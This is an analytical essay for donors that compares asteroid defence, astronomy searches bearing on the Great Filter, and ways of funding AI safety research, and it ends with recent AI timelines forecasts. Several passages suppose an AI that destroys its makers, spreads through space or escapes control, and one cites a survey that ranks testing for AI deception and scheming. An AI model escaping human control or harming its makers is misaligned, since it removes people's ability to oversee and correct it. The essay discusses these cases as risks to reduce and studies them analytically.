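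The estimated chance of an asteroid impact usually rises before it falls to zero. After early observations, the asteroid could be anywhere in a long stretch of space on the date of the possible impact. Suppose the Earth takes up 1% of that stretch. If better observations halve the stretch and the Earth is still inside it, the chance doubles to 2%. In most cases, further observations eventually leave the Earth outside the stretch, and the chance drops to zero.

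### The remaining work

In 2005 Congress set NASA another target, to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA's Office of Inspector General reports that NASA had found about 45% by April 2025, up from 24% in September 2014. In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, blamed the missed target on a lack of sensitive enough telescopes. The objects covered by the target could devastate a region but would not end civilisation. Even the 18-metre object that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 injured more than 1,000 people.

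NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, including dark ones and those that approach from the direction of the Sun. NASA aims to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids wider than 140 metres within five years and 90% within twelve. Funding constraints delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the telescope's cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready, while work on the rest continued. If the telescope launches in June 2028, the latest date NASA has committed to, it should reach 90% around 2040.

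The inspector general also expects the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, to find many more objects than older telescopes can. Discoveries have not surged yet: at the start of December 2026 astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids, and the year's discoveries were a few hundred behind those of 2025, according to the *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre.

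A private donor could try to speed up the survey, but the benefit would be small. On Harris's figures, completing it two years earlier would avoid about 62 expected deaths at most. To match a charity that saves a life for $3,500, the donor would have to do this for about $217,000. A donor might do better by lobbying Congress to protect the budget. Open Philanthropy listed lobbying as an option in 2013 but did not estimate the cost.

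Deflection is further behind. NASA has demonstrated only one method, crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid. In September 2022, its DART mission hit Dimorphos, a body 151 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid, and shortened each of Dimorphos's orbits by around 33 minutes. The European spacecraft Hera arrived in November 2026, and ESA's NEO Coordination Centre reports that Hera's first images show a stadium-sized crater across one flattened face of Dimorphos.

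DART is good evidence that a spacecraft can push an asteroid the size of Dimorphos, given enough warning. It is much weaker evidence that one could push an asteroid large enough to cause extinction, because an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, if equally dense, would have about 290,000 times the mass. A 2006 NASA study, which Open Philanthropy quotes, estimated that nuclear explosions near an asteroid would be 10 to 100 times as effective as the non-nuclear methods it analysed. It also found that 30% to 80% of potentially hazardous objects were on orbits that existing or planned launch systems could not reach.

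Comets are the largest gap in the catalogue. They spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can hardly see them, and a new one may give little warning. A NASA team in 2003 put the danger from comets at about 1% of the original danger from near-Earth asteroids. Newberry, following Toby Ord, puts the chance of a catastrophic comet impact at about one in 120,000 per century, the same as for the remaining asteroids. These estimates differ by a factor of about four, but by either one, comets now make up between a fifth and a half of the remaining danger. The 2003 team also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that comets from the outer solar system cause most impacts large enough for mass extinction.

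Some comets, called dark comets, have no visible tail and are easy to mistake for asteroids. NEO Surveyor should detect some of them by their heat when they come close. The 2003 team doubted that many undetected dead comets were arriving from the outer solar system, because existing surveys would already have found many of them. Even so, the asteroid catalogue is least informative about the impacts that matter most for extinction.

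### Asteroids as a test case

Natural dangers have an unusually long record. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by 80,000 Hours, points out that people can estimate their frequency fairly accurately from history. Sinick's supporters could say that donors should therefore start with asteroids, because a donor who cannot evaluate an asteroid grant could not evaluate an AI grant either.

But the impact record helps with only one part of the calculation, the frequency of impacts. Matheny and Newberry nearly agree on how often a 10-kilometre object hits the Earth. In Matheny's figures, such an impact always causes human extinction, while Newberry gives extinction a 1% chance. Matheny expects a defence programme to avert half the danger, while Newberry uses one in 20 as a placeholder. These two judgments alone make their estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of 1,000, and counting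 craters can't resolve either disagreement. Estimates of how much a grant reduces the risk of extinction are therefore much less precise than the impact frequencies that make asteroids an attractive cause to fund.

Boslough (2019), who studies impact risk, reports some specialists' view that spending on prevention can be justified even when it exceeds the expected benefit, because the future of the planet is at stake. The essay *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known* adds that the planet's value could be called infinite. An infinite value would justify any asteroid programme with any chance of working, but it would equally justify any AI safety programme with such a chance, so it gives no reason to put asteroids first.

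The impact record's main use is to show that the chance of an asteroid ending humanity this century cannot be much above one in a million, whatever one assumes about deflection or survival. The chance is far lower for the asteroids that astronomers have tracked. No comparable record sets an upper limit on the danger from AI. Someone who prefers the asteroid grant because its effect is known must also believe that $100 million spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by less than one in 400 million, or by less than one in 3.6 trillion if the asteroid grant would go to finishing the search. Both claims are very confident, given that nobody has measured how much AI safety spending lowers the risk.

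## Searching the sky for what ends civilisations

A catalogue of asteroids doesn't help with the dangers that civilisations create for themselves. Nobody knows how often those dangers are fatal, because humanity is the only civilisation anyone has observed, and it has survived so far. Astronomers might find other cases. If telescopes and space probes showed how far life usually gets before something stops it, donors would have some idea whether the greatest danger is behind humanity or still ahead, and might spend differently.

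### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson began from the fact that nothing in the sky looks engineered. A civilisation that could travel between stars might settle the whole galaxy within a few million years, and many planets are billions of years older than the Earth. It would probably also make visible changes, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Yet none of some 10²² stars seems to have produced such a civilisation early enough for it to have reached the Earth.

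Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to that kind of expansion: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and the spread into space. At least one of these steps must be much harder than it looks, and the Great Filter is the combined improbability of them all. Humanity has been very lucky if the hard steps came early. If the hard step is the last one, nearly every civilisation that reached humanity's stage has failed to spread into space, and humans have no obvious reason to expect to succeed.

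The fossil record can't show which steps were hard, even though some took much longer than others. Hanson explained why with an example. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails. In the rare successes, the last three locks take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Life on Earth also had limited time, and people can look back on its history only because it succeeded, so the dates of the hard steps are almost no evidence of how hard they were. This is the best reason to look for evidence on other planets.

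Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in the past. In his illustration, life faces eleven obstacles and has a 1% chance of passing each, so one attempt in 10²² succeeds, or about one among all the stars in the observable universe. Humanity has passed ten of the obstacles, but it would still have only a 1% chance of passing the last, which is to avoid self-destruction or a permanent ban on settling space.

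### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that probes would find Mars sterile. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. The filter would have to come later, and might still be ahead. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than bacteria because they would rule out more past steps as the filter. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) gives the general rule that a discovery is worse news the closer the life is to humanity's stage of development. Bostrom still wanted the Mars missions to go ahead, because bad news can be useful.

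The life would have to have arisen independently. Impacts may have thrown rocks carrying microbes from one planet to the other, and Hanson noted that people would learn little from finding life with a shared origin.

Signals from a civilisation are harder to interpret. Hanson expected them to be bad news, because they would show that life reaches humanity's stage easily. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, a review for the International Astronomical Union, argue that if signs of technology proved as common as signs of life, the filter would probably be in the past. Both views can be right, depending on the civilisation's age. One as young as humanity would show only that others get this far, while one that had lasted a million years would show that survival is possible. A donor could not draw any conclusion from a civilisation's existence until astronomers learned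 its age.

A future filter would have to stop almost every civilisation. Bostrom considered asteroid impacts poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse that lasts a thousand years doesn't qualify either, because civilisation would have plenty of time to recover. He thought the most likely candidate was a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always destroys its discoverers. *Great Filter*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the catastrophe must fit what astronomers have already observed. One that left large, obvious ruins would be a poor candidate, because astronomers should have seen them by now.

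### Learning from failed civilisations

Joshua Z thought people undervalued astronomy as a way to study the filter, since humanity arrived late and other civilisations may already have made the fatal mistakes. In *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of explanations for the silence, Ćirković (2009) also concluded that theories involving catastrophes give the best grounds for guarded optimism about current searches.

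Some catastrophes could leave lasting marks. If a physics experiment had turned a planet into a black hole, astronomers might find a dark object with the mass and orbit of a habitable world. Finding many planets like Venus at distances where the climate should be mild would be a warning about runaway heating. But most of the dangers people worry about are among the filters that Joshua Z concedes telescopes would miss. Even enormously better telescopes would not reveal that a disease had wiped out a species. A nuclear war would be visible only to someone looking at the right planet at the right moment, and a civilisation that ran out of resources would leave no direct sign of the cause. Warming of 10°C could also end a civilisation without producing a signal that telescopes would detect.

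Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James were more hopeful in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015). They took several ways humans might destroy themselves and worked out what a distant astronomer could see of each, and for how long.

| Cause of destruction | Possible trace | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Glowing air, lost ozone, thick dust | Up to 5 years |
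| Engineered plague | Methane and ethane from decaying bodies | 1 to 30 years |
| Self-copying machines that consume all life | A surface of fine artificial sand | More than 1,000 years |
| Air pollution | Industrial gases | 10 to 100,000 years |
| Debris in orbit | A ring around the planet | Up to 100,000 years |

These lifetimes largely support Joshua Z's concession. Suppose astronomers could examine 1,000 planets, on each of which a civilisation had destroyed itself at a random time in the past 100 million years. If all the civilisations had died in nuclear wars, the chance of seeing any trace today would be about one in 20,000. If they had all left pollution that lasted 100,000 years, one would be visible on average. A survey of ruins would therefore overcount civilisations that left pollution and miss almost all of those that died in nuclear wars, and a donor who took it as a fair sample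 would fund the wrong things.

The traces are also ambiguous. An asteroid impact can fill an atmosphere with dust, and Earth has industrial gases and orbital debris although its civilisation is alive. Stevens and colleagues thought that confirming a nuclear war would take several different signs in quick succession. The flash of the explosions would be detectable from outside the solar system only if the weapons had about a billion times the energy of today's arsenals.

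Another suggestion is to learn from civilisations that have survived. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, proposes looking for brief laser signals from friendly civilisations within 100 light years, which might send statistics on how young civilisations usually fail. He calls the search a cost-effective protection against existential risk. His case depends on a long series of guesses about what aliens would find economical, and no observation supports the claim that such neighbours almost certainly exist.

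### What a result from Mars would be worth

The value of information is how much better we expect a decision to be once we have learned something. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the filter is ahead, and that probes to Mars have a 30% chance of finding independent life if the filter is ahead, but only 5% if it is behind. Out of 1,000 cases, the filter is ahead in 200, and probes find life in 60 of those. It is behind in the other 800, and probes find life in 40. The filter is therefore ahead in 60 of the 100 cases where probes find life, so finding life raises the probability that it is ahead from 20% to 60%. Finding nothing lowers that probability only to 140 in 900, or about 16%.

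A donor gains from this only if the better grant at 60% differs from the better grant at 16%. Hanson suggested that if the filter is ahead, humanity should give much higher priority to sealed habitats in which some people might survive a disaster. Suppose a donor with $100 million is choosing between such refuges and AI safety, and one unit of benefit is a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk. For illustration, AI safety yields 10 units if the filter is behind us and 4 if it is ahead. Refuges yield 2 units if it is behind us and 20 if it is ahead.

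| What the donor knows | Chance the filter is ahead | AI safety | Refuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search yet | 20% | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Life found | 60% | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Nothing found | 16% | 9.1 | 4.8 |

Without a search, the donor funds AI safety. Nine times in ten the search finds nothing, and the donor still funds AI safety. One time in ten it finds life, and switching to refuges gains 6.4 units. The search is therefore worth 0.64 units on average, and the donor should be willing to spend up to about $6.8 million of the $100 million on it. If donors with a combined $1 billion would all act on the result, the search would be worth about $68 million, assuming returns stay constant.

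If refuges yielded only 8 units when the filter is ahead, they would be worth 5.6 units after a discovery, against 6.4 for AI safety, so the donor would fund AI safety whatever the probes found. The discovery would still be one of the greatest in the history of science, but it would not help this donor decide where to give.

A low figure for refuges may be realistic. If the filter is ahead, it has stopped almost every civilisation, including any that thought of building refuges. Other civilisations probably thought of the precautions that seem obvious to humans. Evidence of a future filter could therefore make every grant look less effective without showing which one is best.

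Even the direction of the change is uncertain. In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) tested Bostrom's argument with three unknown probabilities: that a planet develops simple life, that simple life leads to a civilisation like humanity's, and that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. When they treated the three as independent, finding simple life lowered the expected chance of the last step, as Bostrom had argued. This held whether their prior was spread evenly between 0 and 1 or gave much more weight to very small probabilities.

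But Verendel and Häggström got the opposite result when they assumed that the three probabilities were always equal. In that case, life on Mars would be a sign that the universe is favourable to complexity in general, which would be good news about the last step as well. They thought this assumption too extreme, but showed that a less rigid version could give the same result. The figures of 30% and 5% for Mars already assume that Bostrom is right that life there would be bad news, and data from Mars alone could not confirm that.

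### AI and the empty sky

Joshua Z thought AI was unlikely to be the Great Filter. An AI that destroyed its makers would probably try to control as much matter and energy as it could reach. If it spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, astronomers should be able to see the results. They have seen none, so this sort of AI probably isn't what usually ends civilisations.

An AI might expand so fast that its light reaches Earth only shortly before it does. If it started 100,000 light years away and travelled at half the speed of light, people on Earth would have 100,000 years to notice it. At 99% of the speed of light, they would have only about 1,000. Joshua Z doubted that such speeds were practical, because of collisions with interstellar gas and the need to slow down on arrival. He also thought it unlikely that all AIs would hide, and expected fights between them to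 be visible. His argument about fights is weaker, since AIs that can predict one another's behaviour might divide up space without fighting.

A larger gap in the argument is the case of an AI that destroys its makers and then does not spread into space. Garrett argued in 2024 that superintelligent AI may arrive before a civilisation can live on several planets, and might limit that civilisation's technological life to 100 or 200 years. Even with optimistic figures for everything else, only one or two civilisations in the galaxy would then be sending radio signals at any time. Wilman and colleagues found the implications less clear, because the AI might outlive its makers and be better suited to space travel. Garrett's theory could explain the makers' silence, but it also has to account for the lack of any visible machines.

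If AIs tend to expand, the empty sky is evidence against AI as the filter. It is much weaker evidence about AIs that fail or stay at home. In either case, it doesn't show that AI is safe for humans. If life is so rare that no other civilisation ever existed, nobody else could have built an AI, so we can't infer how dangerous AIs are from the fact that we see none.

Joshua Z himself concluded that any discovery that moves the filter into the past makes AI a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose that a future filter, if there is one, is a danger other than AI and is certain to end humanity. If there is no future filter, suppose AI is the only danger and has a 10% chance of ending humanity. Before the Mars search, the total risk is 28%, and AI accounts for 8 percentage points of that, or 29%. If the probes find nothing, the total falls to 24% but AI's share rises to 35%. If they find life,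 AI's share falls to 6%. Finding nothing is the most likely result, and it would slightly strengthen the case for funding AI safety rather than astronomy.

Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, treats a future filter and an unfriendly AI as anti-correlated, so evidence for one counts against the other. In his models, people can receive warnings of both dangers when at most one is real, and convincing evidence for both may justify more optimism than convincing evidence for only one. That result depends on how the warnings arise. If a future filter, a fatal AI and safety start out equally likely, and each warning makes its danger ten times as likely relative to the other two outcomes, then a second warning lowers the chance of safety from one in 12 to one in 21.

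The missing ruins may also help in choosing a strategy. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Miller and Felton on precautions that would leave a visible trace if they failed, such as building a friendly AI that then got out of control. Astronomers have seen no such traces, so civilisations have probably not repeatedly tried such precautions and failed. Someone who believes in a future filter could take that as a reason to try one. Miller and Felton also give the counterargument that earlier civilisations may have found such a project too difficult or dangerous to attempt.

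### Rare life as the explanation

This matters less if the empty sky needs no special explanation. People often estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of planets that develop life, and how long civilisations last. Using a single best guess for each factor often gives a galaxy full of civilisations, and a catastrophe that kills nearly all of them then seems necessary to explain why we haven't detected any.

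Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this puzzle comes from ignoring uncertainty. In their simplest example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. But when the numbers vary across the full range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because the product is sometimes extremely small.

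They then used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty in the real factors. The average was 27 million civilisations per galaxy, but the median was only 0.32, and there was a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilisations raised that chance to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what counts as evidence. A failed search of 1,000 stars for signals hardly changes the estimate, but the fact that nobody has settled the galaxy changes it a great deal.

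The lack of any sign of alien civilisations mostly affects the estimates that were already most uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that it lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, but at most roughly halves the estimate of how long civilisations last. They concluded that it is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

A donor who believed in a future filter mainly because of the silence should therefore lower the 20% prior. At 5%, with the other Mars figures unchanged, finding life would raise the probability only to 24%. Refuges become the better grant only at one-third, so the search would be worth nothing to this donor.

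However, the same analysis makes a discovery on Mars more informative. If the filter is behind humanity because life hardly ever begins, the chance of finding independent life there should be well below 5%. If that chance is 0.5%, a discovery would raise the probability of a future filter from 5% to 76%. The donor would then switch to refuges, and the search would be worth about $2 million of the $100 million budget. Sandberg and colleagues say that their reassuring conclusion could fail if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, and finding a second origin of life might achieve much of that narrowing.

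These calculations leave out Earth's own life. Bostrom argued that they should, because every observer lives on a planet where intelligent life arose, however rare that is. People who accept the self-indication assumption disagree, because they hold that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Verendel and Häggström side with Bostrom but consider the question unsettled.

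The choice can matter more than anything a probe might find. Suppose there would be 1,000 times as many civilisations at humanity's stage if the filter were ahead. Under the self-indication assumption, a 20% prior that the filter is ahead then rises to 99.6% before anyone has looked at Mars. Finding nothing there would leave that probability above 99%, so this donor would fund refuges either way and the search would again have no value. The search is useful only to donors whose starting beliefs are close enough to the dividing line that a result could move them across it.

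### Claims of life and the price of checking them

So far no claim of life beyond Earth has been strong enough to put into this calculation. In September 2025 NASA announced that a rock sampled by its Perseverance rover on Mars contained a potential biosignature, a combination of minerals and organic carbon that microbes can produce, though chemistry without life might also produce it. In April 2025 a Cambridge team reported possible signs that the distant planet K2-18b has dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes mostly from living things. Other astronomers who reanalysed the observations found no convincing evidence of the gas.

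An ambiguous sign of life is worth much less than a confirmed discovery. Suppose Mars would always show such a sign if it had independent life, and would show one a fifth of the time if it did not. With the original 20% prior, seeing the sign raises the probability of a future filter to 31%, slightly too low for the donor to switch. Confirming the sign would probably require bringing the rock to Earth. An independent review in 2023 put the cost of returning Perseverance's samples at $8 billion to $11 billion, and in January 2026 Congress declined to fund NASA's existing plan.

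A donor's $100 million would be about 1% of that cost. Governments also pay for large telescopes and planetary missions for scientific reasons unrelated to extinction, so a contribution might only replace public money. Stevens and colleagues thought that the James Webb Space Telescope would mostly be limited to planets around small, nearby stars, and that studying Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars would need later instruments. Results from those instruments may come too late to guide decisions about AI.

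Private money can do more where it pays for work that the large agencies neglect. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner pledged $100 million over ten years to Breakthrough Listen, which buys time on existing radio telescopes to look for artificial signals. Searching data that astronomers have already collected for other purposes is cheaper. Stevens and colleagues expected that some traces of dead civilisations might turn up there by chance.

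The cheapest work can be done without a telescope. Sandberg and colleagues changed the argument with calculations and a review of existing estimates, and most of the uncertainty they found concerns how life begins, which chemists can study in a laboratory. Bostrom suspected that searching for aliens might help most by prompting people to think about these larger questions, and he pointed out that scholars could start without waiting for that. A donor with a limit of $6.8 million could afford a few such researchers but not a Mars mission.

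## Funding safety research the way astronomy is funded

The third form of the astronomy objection is that donors should fund work on existential risk the way governments fund most astronomy. Governments don't estimate what astronomy will return, because nobody knows what the next telescope will find. Public agencies pay for instruments and research grants, and astronomers publish what they learn and advise on what to build next.

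The best argument for funding safety research like astronomy is that it doesn't require an estimate of how much each grant reduces the risk. XiXiDu and Sinick complained that nobody has measured this. Specialists can often tell that one study is more promising than another even when they can't put a number on either, so a donor can spend a fixed budget sensibly by following their ranking. Open publication also helps, because others can avoid repeating a failed project. Spreading money over researchers with different ideas limits the damage if one grant-maker's theory of how AI will develop is mistaken.

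A directed grant pays for a result that the funder has chosen in advance. That works well for asteroids, where everyone knows what the catalogue should contain, but less well for AI if nobody is sure which results would make it safe.

### The decadal survey

Every ten years the US National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science, ask astronomers what the country should pay for next. The seventh of these decadal surveys, Astro2020, came out in November 2021. Physics Today's *Astro2020 proposes new approaches to realizing projects* (2021) describes how it worked. Astronomers sent in nearly 900 white papers, short documents arguing for a research question or an instrument. Thirteen panels and a 20-member committee held more than 25 meetings, and the committee wrote a single set of priorities for NASA and the other agencies sponsoring the survey. The process also includes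 evaluating each large project's cost and technical risk. About halfway through the decade, a separate group reviews progress but can't change the priorities, as Thomas explains in a report on the review of the 2010 survey.

The list has a political purpose as well as a scientific one. Winning support from federal policymakers may matter more than the ranking itself, according to Scientific American's *Hunt for Alien Life Tops Next-Gen Wish List for U.S. Astronomy*. The National Academies also see agreement among astronomers as a defence against groups lobbying for projects the rest of the field doesn't want.

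Astro2020's top priority for space was a programme to develop several large telescopes in parallel. The first would cost about $11 billion, observe planets 10 billion times fainter than their stars, and launch in the first half of the 2040s (Lowry, 2021, *New Report Charts Path for Next Decade of Astronomy and Astrophysics*). It could supply some of the evidence about life elsewhere that a donor interested in the Great Filter would want, but not for about two decades.

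Agencies mostly follow the surveys on their largest projects. GAO, the US government's audit office, traced all three major space telescopes in NASA's 2021 portfolio to earlier surveys. The James Webb Space Telescope, the top priority of the 2001 survey, launched in December 2021. The Roman Space Telescope, the top priority of the 2010 survey, launched on 30 August 2026 (Rabie, *Trump Repeatedly Tried to Cancel the Roman Space Telescope*, 2026). Three White House budgets proposed ending Roman and a fourth proposed a severe cut, but Congress kept funding it (Space Daily, *Trump targeted the Roman Space Telescope for cancellation or crippling cuts*, 2026). The survey's backing probably helped, though legislators are also reluctant to abandon a project after spending billions on it.

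The method's record on cost is poor. The 2001 survey recommended nine space missions for a combined $5 billion. SpaceNews reported that NASA had launched two of them by the end of the decade, at two to three times the estimated cost. Aerospace America found that the Webb telescope's development cost reached $8.8 billion, against a 2008 estimate of $5 billion, and that in 2013 NASA spent more on it than on the rest of its astrophysics combined. Martin Elvis, who served on an Astro2020 panel, told Physics Today that the second-ranked project normally "never happened", because the first had used up the money. Fiona Harrison, co-chair of the Astro2020 committee, said that building NASA's four proposed large missions one after another would take 80 to 100 years.

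Small projects suffer too. Over two decades, the success rate for astronomy grant applications to the National Science Foundation fell from 45% to 25% or less because funding did not keep pace with the number of applications. Reviewers also seem to favour established researchers. When NASA hid applicants' names from reviewers for some of its observing programmes, early-career astronomers began to win a larger share. A field that ranks its own priorities is open to the same bias, since its panels consist mostly of people who have already succeeded in it.

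The ranking also leaves the size of the budget to politicians. For 2027, the White House requested $3.9 billion for NASA's science, a House committee approved $6 billion, and a Senate subcommittee proposed $7.43 billion (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). A ranked list of safety projects likewise doesn't show a private donor how many to fund before work on asteroids or refuges becomes a better use of the money.

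Astronomy mainly produces knowledge about the universe, and astronomers are the best judges of which knowledge is worth having. Safety researchers lack this advantage because their work is supposed to prevent a catastrophe, and a result can impress every specialist in the field without affecting whether an AI company builds something dangerous.

### An expert ranking of safety research

The nearest equivalent in AI safety comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, many of them authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 according to how far they agreed with two statements:

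- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly lower the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These were the top six:

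| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
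| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Testing and monitoring scored well, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn ranked near the bottom. Several security areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to AI systems, for example, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, which suggests that it needs more than $10 million. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable.

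The exact order means little with so few raters. If one of the four people who rated the top area's tractability had scored it a point lower, its promise would have been 20.00 and it would have come third. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. The average respondent rated only about five areas, so hardly anyone compared distant parts of the field, and an area could rank higher simply because its raters were generous. The Astro2020 committee had to agree on one set of priorities for the whole of astronomy, but O'Brien and colleagues had no stage where people did this for their field. Because the answers were anonymous, they also couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own research.

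The two statements also shaped the result. A safety measure could prevent many accidents that kill 100 people without reducing the risk of extinction. The request for measurable progress within two years counts against work whose benefits come later or are hard to measure, as O'Brien and colleagues partly acknowledge. The survey is therefore a poor guide for a patient funder, who is looking for that kind of work.

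The ranking took only about seven months from the first consultations with experts to publication, while Astro2020 took several years. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues noted that new kinds of model had already raised problems their list did not cover. A donor could reasonably use a ranking like this to decide which proposals to read first, and repeat the ranking every year.

### What academic and public money already does

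Some supporters of ordinary science think the usual estimates of AI safety spending are far too low because they leave out spending on academics who work on related problems for other reasons. Research on making AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, or on understanding how they reach their answers, may help with advanced AI even if the researchers never think about extinction.

Suppose 90,000 academics work on AI, 2% of their work bears on the safety of advanced systems, and that work is worth a fifth as much as work aimed directly at the problem. Their contribution would equal that of 90,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 360 full-time safety researchers, which could match or exceed a small specialist field. If the work is worth only a fiftieth as much, the total falls to 36. Many safety researchers would choose the lower figure, because they think the hardest problems need people deliberately trying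 to solve them.

A donor could draw two conclusions from the higher figure. One is that AI safety is less neglected than it looks, so an extra dollar achieves less. This changes the comparison with other causes only if AI safety gets more of this accidental help than they do. Research on ageing, for example, gets a lot of it from the rest of medicine. The other conclusion is that universities are good at this work and should get more of the money. They have senior researchers who can train students, and such supervision is scarce in many specialist groups.

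Opponents of large-scale public funding worry about quality. If a government suddenly spent billions on AI safety, researchers would relabel whatever they were already doing, and weak projects might soon outnumber good ones. The researchers running the weak ones would then review one another's applications and train the next generation. In medicine, clinical trials eventually expose treatments that don't work, but AI safety has no comparable test for the dangers that matter most.

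This worry seems overstated as an argument against public money in particular. Publicly funded mathematics and machine learning make good progress, and private grant-makers also rely on reputation when they can't judge the technical details. The lack of a test is a more serious problem, whoever pays. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a safety paper may contain a correct proof about a system unlike any that companies will build. Researchers under pressure to show results tend to choose problems where progress is visible, and the preference for testing and monitoring in the survey may partly reflect that.

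### Waiting for the design

A different argument for basic science is that safety work is premature until people know how advanced AI will be built. Thirty years ago, much AI research was about programs that followed hand-written rules. A donor who spent a fortune making those programs safe would have learned very little about today's models, which learn from data. If the first truly dangerous systems differ as much from today's models, a $1 million grant made once the design is known might achieve more than $1 billion spent now.

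Supporters of this view compare the fear of an AI catastrophe to a fear that some undiscovered law of physics could end the universe. Nobody could sensibly spend money on direct prevention without knowing which theory was correct, so the whole prevention budget would go to ordinary physics. They think a budget for preventing an AI catastrophe should likewise pay for basic research on the mind and intelligence.

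The comparison with rule-based programs was reasonable in 2010, but it has become much weaker. Forecasters who expect dangerous AI within a year or two are extrapolating from current models, which a completely new design is unlikely to replace that quickly. Some useful work also depends little on the design. A company needs to stop thieves from copying its AI system whatever its design, and new safety researchers take years to train. Basic research on intelligence could itself make dangerous AI arrive sooner, since a better theory of the mind might help people build more powerful AI before they know how to control it.

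### How much time there is

Delay frustrates astronomers, but it rarely makes their work worthless. A telescope that launches in 2045 instead of 2040 will find almost the same planets. By contrast, research on how to control an AI system may be useless if it is finished after the system has escaped control.

The nearest deadlines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

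Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They take this to mean that AI has increased the pace of progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a large increase by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

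These forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August, and the large revision followed in November. The November forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which METR said could plausibly be 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. But the simple extrapolations Lifland and colleagues tried with several kinds of data all gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

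In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. For example, AI may speed up the search for drugs while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended work such as research. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

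These two views conflict less than they seem to. An AI company could automate its own research in 2027 while hospitals and courts changed slowly. The views differ on whether AI can do open-ended research, and whether slow institutions would still hold back a system that could. Slow adoption gives people more time to deal with job losses or misuse, but less protection against a system that is dangerous inside the company that built it.

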